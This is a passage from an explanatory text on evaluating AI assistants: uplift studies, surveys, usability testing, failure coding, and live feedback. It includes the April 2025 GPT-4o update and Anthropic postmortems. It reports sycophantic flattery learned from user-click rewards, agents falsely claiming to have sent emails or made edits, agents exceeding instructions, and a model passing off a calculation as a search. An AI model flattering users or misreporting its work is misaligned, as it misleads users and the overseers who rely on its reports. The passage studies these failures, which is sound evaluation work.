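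The essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests a way to supply the missing comparison. Researchers would estimate how long each of 50 set tasks would take a person without AI, then pay engineers to do them with the latest model. At about an hour per task, the essay estimates a cost of roughly $10,000 for each new model. This is cheap, but any error in the time estimates distorts the calculated speedup. If a task estimated at 80 hours would really take 40, the calculated speedup is twice the true one.

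Data from ordinary work can cover far more people than a trial can. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million work events from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents increased the lines of code added by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But the number of issues resolved did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, which offset at least part of the gain in writing code. Because the tools were not randomly assigned, the method has to assume that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths.

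This makes it risky to infer productivity from the volume of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study are not AI labs, but the findings are a reason to check whether the extra code led to more finished work.

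### Faster work and more valuable work

Even when timing is accurate, the measured speedup depends on which tasks are timed. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) points out that people change what they do once AI makes some tasks quicker. It distinguishes the speedup on old tasks, which people would have done without AI, from the speedup on new tasks, which they choose when they have it. The gain in the value of what they produce should usually fall between the two.

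In METR's example, an engineer works four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time needed for a pull request. The engineer keeps the same schedule, so they still write four documents a day but now write eight pull requests instead of four.

- Old tasks: 8 hours without AI ÷ 6 hours with it = 1.33
- New tasks: 12 hours without AI ÷ 8 hours with it = 1.50

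If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, a factor of 1.41. The three measures differ more as AI's effect grows. When AI makes pull requests five times as fast instead of twice as fast, and each originally took five hours, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

A person asked how much AI has sped up their work will probably think of what they did this week. That may include what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has reduced the effort involved. The two 20-hour tasks in the invented example might be of this kind. If the developer would never have spent 40 hours on them, AI did not save those hours, although it did make work possible that has some value.

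This can't explain the mistake in the 2025 trial, where developers set the tasks beforehand and misjudged how long those tasks took. Self-reports can therefore be wrong because people misjudge the time saved, or because they count time saved on work of little value. METR's ordering of the three measures also assumes that people know which tasks AI speeds up, but the trial suggests that they often don't.

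### What 349 workers reported

METR asked about both speed and value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students, founders and managers. METR asked three questions about value, including how many months respondents would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire instead. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, but the median for speed was 3 times. If METR had asked only about speed, AI would have seemed considerably more useful.

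The survey reached people the trials could not, because a developer who refuses to spend an afternoon without AI can still fill in a questionnaire. METR could also ask about things that are hard to time, such as where AI had helped most and whether it had taken harmful actions. Repeating the same questions can show how perceptions change. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

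The March 2025 figure falls within the period of METR's first trial, which measured a slowdown. The people, tasks and measures were different, so both results could be right, but METR has several reasons to suspect that the answers were too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR thinks the most likely reason is that this knowledge made their answers more realistic. The knowledge could also have made their answers too cautious, or their work may have been different from that of the other groups.

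METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that this was a gain in quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

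The sample adds further doubt because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Consistent answers are only limited reassurance, since someone can be consistently wrong. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which fits a large perceived benefit. But METR calls this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries and because employers receive most of the value of an employee's extra work.

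In a 2025 study, developers overestimated their gain by roughly 40 percentage points. Subtracting this gap from the survey's estimate would be wrong, because it comes from 16 people using older tools and concerns time rather than value. According to METR, the 2025 study is the only one to have compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure.

Companies nonetheless use staff surveys to judge whether AI is accelerating their research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because accurate answers are hard to get. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over individual staff. Managers may see more of the final output, but they would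 still have to imagine what their team would have done without AI.

### Liking a tool that makes work slower

After the 2025 trial ended, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed fully explain this. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, although one noticed no difference. A programmer might sensibly accept 119 minutes of easy work instead of 100 minutes of hard work, but an employer paying by the hour might object.

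Satisfaction and measured benefit are separate outcomes. Asking these developers only whether they liked the assistant would have missed the slowdown, and timing alone would have missed whatever made most of them keep using it. The two outcomes can also differ in the opposite direction, as in the search engine experiment, where people found more relevant documents on some topics without reporting significantly greater satisfaction.

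User studies therefore need to measure both, and to be careful about what they ask people to judge. Users are the best source on whether the work felt easier and whether they want to keep the tool. They are less reliable on how much time it saved, because they have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. The developers in METR's trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

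## Hands-on testing, observation and interviews

In the trials described so far, researchers chose in advance which outcome to measure, such as accuracy or time. This works only if they already know what might go wrong. To find failures that nobody has thought to measure, researchers use qualitative methods. They try the assistant out freely, watch people use it, inspect it against a list of principles, interview users, or ask them to keep a diary.

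Suppose a company has built an assistant that turns meeting recordings into minutes. The minutes do well on an automated test that checks names, dates and decisions, and the company wants to know what the test has missed. Hands-on testing, observation and interviews would each probably reveal something different.

### Experts trying to make it fail

In open-ended testing, people who know the subject or the technology look for ways to make the assistant fail, and record each request and reply. Testers do better with some direction. For their workshops on voice assistants, Doran and Dahl picked each topic in advance, such as negation or expressions of time, and opened with a few examples. They warn that people told to "just test it" can fall back on requests they already know will work. Their volunteers logged queries in a shared document so that others could try variations on them. They also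 tried a simpler version of a question first, to check that the assistant had the information and that any failure came from misunderstanding the question.

Small changes in wording, such as "is this Monday or Tuesday" instead of "is it Monday or Tuesday", changed how some assistants responded. According to Doran and Dahl, developers miss such failures because users whose requests fail try simpler wording until something works and then stick to it, so difficult requests become rare in the data that developers study. Those assistants are old now, but the explanation could apply to newer products too.

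An expert testing the minutes assistant might give it a meeting full of sarcasm and half-promises. Open-ended testing can also pick up problems that testers sense but can't yet define. Some of OpenAI's testers, for example, felt uneasy about a GPT-4o update before its release. Such testing is less good at finding what confuses beginners, because experts rarely find the same things confusing.

### Watching people think aloud

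In a think-aloud session, a typical user does a task while saying whatever comes to mind, and a researcher watches and takes notes. In the strict version, the researcher says nothing except "keep talking" when the user falls silent. Many practitioners also ask questions such as "What did you expect to happen?", which bring out more detail but interfere more with the task.

*The Science of Usability Testing* (Fox, 2015) reviews experiments with conflicting results on how much thinking aloud during a task changes what people do. In one experiment, people who explained every step made fewer errors and finished sooner than people who worked in silence. In another, a strict version of thinking aloud made no difference to performance, but a looser version slowed people down and increased their mental workload. Studies that compare task times, as METR's did, should therefore let people work quietly.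 Fox also cites a study in which practising testers often asked questions to confirm problems they already suspected.

Thinking aloud is best for finding misunderstandings. A user of the minutes assistant might say "good, it's sent" when the assistant has only saved a draft. An expert grading the finished minutes would see nothing wrong.

### Inspecting a product against principles

In expert inspection, which designers call heuristic evaluation, several evaluators separately examine the product, without users, and note where it breaks a short list of principles. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, used nine principles, including "provide clearly marked exits" and "prevent errors", because existing guidelines had about a thousand rules, which intimidated developers. In four experiments, the average evaluator found between 20% and 51% of the known problems.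 The evaluators were students and computer professionals, not usability specialists, but pooling the reports of three to five of them gave fairly good results.

The two voice systems in those experiments were especially hard to inspect because a spoken message is gone before an evaluator can study it. Today's voice assistants presumably have the same problem.

*User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) compared four methods on one product before its release. Inspection by specialists found the most serious problems with the least effort but also produced many low-priority complaints.

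Researchers have since updated the principles for AI. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew 14 principles from 106 papers and used them to evaluate nine AI agents. One principle is that users should always be able to override an agent. Another puts consistency ahead of accuracy, because people can adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, used 11 principles to assess how 12 AI products collect user feedback. Each person independently rated three products on a four-point scale with no middle option.

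Inspection is good at finding missing controls and unclear wording. An inspector would quickly notice if the minutes assistant had no way to undo an edit. But inspectors only predict what will trouble users, and Nielsen and Molich themselves advised adding think-aloud sessions.

### Interviews and diaries

An interviewer can ask about things that never come up in an hour's testing, such as why somebody stopped using an assistant or which tasks they refuse to give it. But interviews are limited by what people remember. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, began a survey of 73 experienced users by asking each to describe a time when an AI agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and the answers covered just 14 of the 23 types of failure the researchers had already identified.

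The researchers then showed each person short scenarios illustrating five of the types. For each of the 23 types, at least one person reported having experienced it. Of the 16 people who read about an excessively flattering or apologetic agent, 13 said they had encountered one, although nobody had mentioned this when relying on memory. An interviewer could therefore start with an open question and then offer examples. However, a vivid scenario might wrongly persuade people that something similar had happened to them.

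Diaries rely less on memory because people write entries soon after the event. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), people who used AI for emotional support answered 12 questions within a few hours of a conversation and could attach the transcript. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), 25 patients wrote 587 entries over four weeks about asking language models health questions. The researchers never corrected the models' answers, which kept the diaries closer to ordinary use.

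A diary kept over several weeks can show how habits change. Users of the minutes assistant might check every line in the first week and none by the fourth, which a single session could not reveal. Diaries also show how the setting affects use. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind users of Be My AI, an app that describes images, noted how familiar their surroundings were and whether they were short of time.

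Diarists can record only the failures they notice, and someone who can't see a picture may have no way of knowing that its description is wrong. The instructions also affect what people write down. Participants in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reported three AI experiences they found interesting or noteworthy, so routine annoyances probably went unrecorded. In later interviews, they could add to their answers and respond to the researchers' early interpretations.

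### Thirty-one novices and two AI agents

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, combined thinking aloud with interviews. They recruited 31 people who had never used an AI agent, most of whom used chatbots often. In an hour-long video call, each person attempted two tasks with OpenAI's Operator or a rival product, Manus, spending up to 20 minutes on each. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, or work out how best to spend $2,000 on personal development. The researchers had checked beforehand that the tasks were feasible, and most people completed them reasonably well.

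The problems lay in how people and agents worked together. Some participants typed only the first step of the task, expecting to give the rest later, but the agent treated that step as the whole job. Operator often asked people to take over the browser and sign in to a slide-making website. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Some participants wanted regular progress updates, while others found Manus's detailed logs overwhelming.

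Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many people didn't realise that anything had failed. Others blamed their computer's security settings or their own mistakes. The researchers learned this because, whenever progress stopped, the interviewer asked people what they thought was happening. A session log would have recorded the freeze but not the user's explanation for it.

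Participants still rated the agents highly. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the average for each combination of agent and task ranged from about 70 to 91. Shome and colleagues think that both the praise and the problems were real, though novelty may have raised the scores. A company that relied on the questionnaire would have had little reason to look for the silent freezes.

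The ratings also changed with the task. Manus scored 21 points higher than Operator for slides but 11 points lower for holidays. Each average came from only 10 to 13 people. Operator has since become part of ChatGPT's agent, so its faults may be gone. The study had no comparison group working without an agent, so it can't show whether the agents helped.

### Turning notes into evidence

Hands-on testing produces notes, recordings and transcripts. Transcripts from benchmarks can be useful too, because they can reveal grading errors that the scores alone don't show. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes a model that correctly refused a request but scored zero because its wording didn't match the automated grader's pattern.

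To turn such material into evidence, researchers sort it in a way that other people can check. They begin by giving each failure a short label in their own words, without a fixed list, and then group similar labels into categories. Six invented notes on the minutes assistant might produce this:

| Note | Free label | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Priya said she might send the budget. Minutes say she will. | Turned "might" into "will" | Overstated certainty |
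| Minutes say everyone agreed on the venue. Two people objected. | Left out objections | Overstated certainty |
| Said it had deleted the salary discussion. It's still on page 2. | Claimed an edit it hadn't made | False report of work |
| Said it had emailed the team. Nobody got anything. | Claimed to have sent an email | False report of work |
| Asked for half a page, got three. | Ignored length | Departed from request |
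| Asked it to fix one name. It also cut the action list. | Made an extra change | Departed from request |

Next, the researcher defines each category precisely enough for someone else to apply it. "False report of work" might mean that the assistant says it has completed an action when it has not. The definition would include partly finished edits that the assistant reports as complete, and exclude mistakes about what people said in the meeting.

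A colleague then labels a sample of notes without seeing the researcher's labels. Suppose both label 40 further notes. They agree that 8 contain a false report and that 26 do not. The researcher alone finds a false report in 4 notes, and the colleague alone finds one in 2. They agree on 34 of the 40 notes, or 85%.

Some of that agreement could be luck. The researcher says yes to 30% of the notes and the colleague to 25%. If they were labelling at random at those rates, they would both say yes 7.5% of the time and both say no 52.5% of the time, so they would agree on 60% of the notes. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 40% they achieved:

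κ = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people should also discuss the six notes they disagreed about. Perhaps the assistant said it had checked the names but left one misspelt, and the definition doesn't say whether a careless check counts. Once they have settled such cases, they can count the category reliably, and a programmer may be able to write an automated check for it.

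### Coding 163,487 posts

Mittal and colleagues developed their 23 types of failure in much the same way, from posts in eight Reddit communities. They first agreed to include cases where an agent exceeded its instructions or falsely claimed to have finished something, and to exclude general complaints, service outages, and tasks that were too hard for the agent. One researcher then read posts until she had 15 relevant ones from each community, and the team built its first categories from these 120.

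To find what they had missed, the researchers gave a language model the categories and had it search larger and larger samples for failures that didn't fit any of them. They reviewed each suggestion themselves and stopped when a round produced nothing new. This added six categories.

A language model then labelled all 163,487 posts. To check its labels, two researchers independently labelled 95 posts without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.71, then settled on final labels. Measured against those, about 95% of the failures the model reported were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures. Across all the posts it found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the real number is probably higher because of the ones it missed.

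Some qualitative researchers do not report a measure of agreement between the people assigning labels. Shome and colleagues, for example, settled their labels through discussion. This is accepted practice in their field, but readers cannot tell how often two people working separately would have chosen the same label.

### How many testers are enough?

Suppose that a problem affects a share p of testers, and that testers are independent of one another. The chance that a single tester misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n testers miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

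1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of testers affected | Chance that 5 testers find it | Chance that 20 testers find it | Testers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | over 99% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 299 |

A few testers will find most of the common problems but few of the rare ones. The same arithmetic helps explain why Mittal and colleagues needed more than their first 120 posts. If a type of failure appeared in 1% of relevant posts, a random sample of 120 would contain no examples of it about 30% of the time.

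By the same formula, a failure that occurs in 14% of sessions has about a 5% chance of not appearing in any of 20 sessions. A company that watches 20 people use its assistant and sees no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

For AI assistants it often makes more sense to count sessions than people, because the same request from the same person can produce a good answer one day and a bad one the next. One successful try therefore does not rule out a problem.

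### Where the five-user rule came from

Many designers believe that five users are enough for a usability test. The number comes from *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), which fitted its model to 11 studies of ordinary software, such as calendars and telephone banking. On average, one user or evaluator found 31% of the problems. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) used that average to calculate that five users would find about 85%.

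Nielsen recommended spending a budget for 15 users on three rounds of five, with repairs after each round, because a repair can fail or cause new problems. He also said that the formula holds only for people who use a product in similar ways. He did not mean that five users were enough to declare a product sound. Nielsen and Landauer calculated that, for a fairly large project, the return per dollar was highest with about three users, but testing as many as 15 was still worthwhile.

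The 31% is also an average across studies that ranged from 12% to 58%. If each user finds 12% of the problems, five users would find only 47% of them. The 12% figure came from a test of a suite of office programs, in which 15 people found 145 problems, 76 of which affected just one person. An AI assistant that writes, searches and edits files is more like an office suite than a calendar.

Even within one product, some problems are much easier to find than others, so using the average in the formula overestimates how many problems a test will find. Suppose half of a product's problems affect 57% of users and the other half affect 5%. The average is still 31%, but five users would find about 99% of the first half and 23% of the second, or 61% overall instead of the 84% the formula gives.

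Critics soon produced real examples. Fox describes Spool and Schroeder's test of shopping websites, in which the first five users of one site found just 35% of the problems and the eighteenth was still finding new ones. In *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, Woolrych and Cockton (2001) found that the formula correctly predicted how many problems their own test would find. But even with nearly twice the recommended number of users, the test could have been highly misleading about how frequent and severe those problems were.

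How many problems a test finds also depends on which users happen to take part. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and drew random groups from them. Groups of five found 85% of the problems on average, as Nielsen had calculated, but one group found only 55% and another 99%. With ten users the worst group found 80%, and with twenty it found 95%. A company runs its test only once, so it can't tell what share of the problems its group found.

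MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* argues that five users should find 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users on a given set of tasks. It adds that this estimate no longer holds if the tasks or users change, or if people explore freely. Most people use an AI assistant by exploring freely, so testing with five users is a reasonable way to start improving an assistant but is not enough to approve it.

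### Different evaluators find different problems

Adding users doesn't help if the evaluator misses the problems they run into. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators the same videos of four test sessions. Together, the evaluators reported 93 problems. Only 20% of these were reported by all four, and 46% were each reported by only one.

Experience doesn't solve this. In *What you get is what you see*, a later study by Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), 19 experienced professionals, divided into two groups, watched recorded sessions. On average, each reported about a third of the problems their group found. They also disagreed about severity. At least 24% of the problems that several people reported were rated critical by one person and minor by another.

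Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003) reviewed 11 studies of think-aloud tests, inspections and a stricter step-by-step method in *The evaluator effect*. Average agreement between two evaluators of the same system ranged from 5% to 65%, and no method was consistently better than the others. They attribute the disagreement to vague goals, procedures and criteria for what counts as a problem. Written category definitions should help make those criteria clearer. Giving evaluators the same tasks should also help, since Sauro, Atkins and colleagues note in *Is What You See What You Get?* that evaluators' reports differ more when less is held constant between them.

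Problems can be real even when few evaluators report them. Evaluators in Nielsen and Molich's experiments raised few false alarms, and even the weaker ones sometimes found problems that stronger ones had missed, which is a good reason to combine several people's reports. If each evaluator independently found a third of the problems, three together would find about 70%.

But the disagreement makes it risky to compare products by counting problems. If one person reports 12 problems with assistant A and another reports 20 with assistant B, the second person may simply be more observant. A company choosing between the two should have the same people test both.

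### What a single failure can prove

These findings are only anecdotal evidence of how common a failure is. Of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, only 1.4% involved agents giving in to the user despite contrary evidence, while 2.5% involved leaks of private information. Yet when they surveyed experienced users, 15 out of 17 had experienced the first failure and only 1 out of 14 the second. Across all 23 types of failure, how often people reported a failure on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many survey participants had experienced it.

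The survey can't measure precisely how often failures happen. With 14 participants, one report of a leak is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 34%. The sample also leaned towards software engineers and researchers, who made up about three-quarters of it. Having encountered a failure once is weak evidence of how often it happens. Participants also couldn't report failures they didn't notice, and they considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice.

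However, one confirmed case is enough to show that a failure is possible. If the maker of the minutes assistant promises that it never reports work it hasn't done, the email that nobody received disproves the promise, whatever the assistant's average score. Confirming a case means keeping the transcript and checking that the user wasn't at fault. Researchers can do this for their own sessions but usually not for a post on Reddit.

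Hands-on testing showed the company that it should look for false reports, but measuring how often they occur requires a random sample of ordinary sessions. The company could draw 200 sessions and have two people label them using the definition of a false report. If 6 sessions contained one, the estimated rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%.

Some failures matter even when they are too rare for either approach to catch reliably. If the assistant sent one company's minutes to another in one session in a thousand, 20 test sessions would have about a 2% chance of catching it. With 10,000 sessions a day, it would happen about ten times a day, and the company would probably first hear of it from a customer.

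## Feedback and complaints from live use

An assistant with millions of users handles more conversations in an hour than researchers could stage in a trial, and the users bring their own tasks. Developers learn from explicit feedback, which users give by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down or writing a complaint, and from implicit feedback, which developers infer from behaviour such as asking the same question again or coming back the next day.

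Developers use the same feedback to compare versions of an assistant. In an A/B test, a company gives a random group of users a new version, leaves another group on the old one, and compares how the two groups behave. The company has to choose which behaviour to measure, and a version can do better on that measure while serving people worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, and OpenAI regularly updated its personality and helpfulness. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how the company chose the April update. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these, a version that staff called HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely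 to return to it daily.

Before OpenAI releases a model, staff who specialise in model behaviour talk to it, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that some of them said an update felt slightly off. The update had good test scores and A/B results, so the company had to decide whether to hold it back because of a few people's impressions. It released the update on 24 and 25 April.

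Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. The update had made the model sycophantic, or excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

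The restored version, from late March, also had this fault. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back to an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

Accounts differ on whether the testers had identified the problem. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion never became a formal warning. Either way, the testers had only their impressions to weigh against the favourable A/B results.

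### Why the checks missed the flattery

OpenAI's automated tests covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It could have included such a test, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI's own guidelines prohibited sycophancy. The safety tests focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, but flattery can harm users who have no bad intentions.

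The A/B tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. Flattery can improve all of these. Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 10,000 would include about seven such people, too few to change the average much. Some of them might return more often because the assistant agreed with them.

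Short tests can also miss reactions that take time to develop. For example, a user might enjoy an assistant's compliments at first but distrust it within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The way OpenAI trained the update made the A/B results even less informative. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes highly scored kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was not an independent check on the training because it used the same clicks, and a model trained to win users' approval might well win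 it without being more useful.

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) cites researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes a prompt and rates the reply. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are collected this way. A professional who grades a reply to someone else's prompt has less reason to enjoy the praise in it.

Choosing between versions of an assistant can favour flattery even if nobody trains for it. Suppose one version raises the daily return rate by two percentage points because it is more useful. Another raises it by three points, one from usefulness and two from flattery. An A/B test on return rates would select the less useful version. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares this selection to reinforcement learning, because releasing only the updates that improve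 retention repeatedly selects for retention.

It is unclear whether companies intend this. Lambert has talked to people who lead behaviour training at several labs and reports that increasing retention is not a concern of theirs. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that return rates had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team by April 2025. The people who train a model may not be the ones who choose which version to release.

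Lambert also raises the possibility that the update was a better assistant for most requests and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test may have been accurate for the average user but was still a poor basis for the decision.

### What OpenAI changed in its review

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and formally consider behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try certain updates before release, and to announce even subtle changes.

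A sycophancy test detects only sycophancy. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a broader check. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the candidate model write a new reply. Automated graders then search the new replies for undesirable behaviour and estimate how common it will be after release.

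In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the typical estimate of how often a fault occurs was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a fault really occurred in 10 of every 100,000 messages, the estimate might be 15 or about 7. The worst estimates were wrong by a factor of about ten. Before release, the check would also have revealed a new fault, in which a model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search.

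OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It also produces only one new reply per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. It might reveal that a new model flatters people more often, but finding out how the flattery affects them requires studying users.

### Faults that users noticed before the tests did

Live feedback can also expose ordinary technical faults. In early August 2025, users began reporting worse replies from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that one cause was an error that sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

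The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. At the end of August, after an unrelated change, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Early complaints about such an error are hard to interpret. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of normal replies and 20% of faulty ones lead to a complaint. When 0.8% of replies are faulty, the overall complaint rate rises only from 1% to 1.15%, which could easily be normal variation. When 16% are faulty, it rises to about 4%.

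Anthropic also limits its engineers' access to private conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users but makes faults harder to reproduce, so a complaint with the conversation attached is much more useful than a post saying that Claude has got worse.

Users of Claude Code reported another decline in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

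- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. Its tests had correctly shown slightly worse results and much faster replies, but users said they would rather have the better results. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a feature to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use all missed the bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April.
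- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep most final replies to 100 words or fewer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After the complaints, a broader set of evaluations included one that showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Better tests eventually caught the effect of the word limit, and a test that left sessions idle for an hour might have caught the memory bug. But no accuracy test could have shown whether users preferred speed or quality.

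A complaint can also lead developers to a fault that users haven't described. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users found it oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff looked for verbal habits that might explain this and found that the model's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. They later traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per reply as elsewhere.

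Developers can also turn complaints into benchmarks. For *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI built an evaluation from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Without web access, the new model made 9.6% fewer false claims on these conversations than earlier models. On a separate test of medicine, law and finance, the reduction was 19.7%. The two tests cover different topics, but a developer who saw only the second result might have overestimated the improvement on the errors users had noticed.

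These reports describe complaints that led to the discovery of real faults. They don't show how many other complaints were false alarms, or how many faults nobody reported.

### Inferring dissatisfaction from 70,000 conversations

Most users never click a feedback button. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, tried to learn about user experience from what people do in ordinary conversations. The researchers, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese company Tencent, used more than 70,000 interaction logs from one widely used Chinese assistant. The users had volunteered their conversations for research and service improvement. The resulting benchmark has 7,400 test cases:

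- 2,000 ask a model to judge whether a user was satisfied with a reply.
- 4,900 ask it to write a better reply where the original one had received negative feedback.
- 500 ask it to respond to a complaint.

To infer dissatisfaction, the researchers studied what people did around the time they clicked "dislike" and wrote rules to find similar behaviour elsewhere. A language model then checked the matches. In a sample of 40,000 sessions, they found these signals:

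| Signal | What the researchers looked for | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | A message very similar to the previous one | 10,337 |
| Rephrase | The previous request in different words | 4,773 |
| Skim | A new message sent too soon to have read the reply properly | 756 |
| Complain | Phrases that express a complaint | 199 |
| Dismiss | Phrases that dismiss the reply | 187 |
| Dislike | A click on the dislike button | 65 |

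The rule for skimming shows how much judgement goes into such a measure. It counts a message as a skim if

time until the next message ÷ length of the reply < 0.15 seconds per character

and the message also arrives within 30 seconds. For a reply of 100 characters, the limit is 15 seconds. For anything over 200 characters, the 30-second limit applies. Replies in the judging task averaged about 800 characters, so for a typical reply the rule simply asks whether the user wrote again within half a minute.

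Users gave only about one explicit dislike for every 615 sessions, a rate of 0.16%. If that rate were typical, an A/B test would need roughly 270,000 sessions with each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in dislikes. The inferred signals are 250 times as common, but their meaning is much less certain. Repeated and rephrased requests make up 93% of all signals. Someone who asks twice for a poem about autumn may be unhappy with the first poem or have liked it enough to want another. A user who skims a response may have found the answer in the first line.

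### Can a model tell which replies users disliked?

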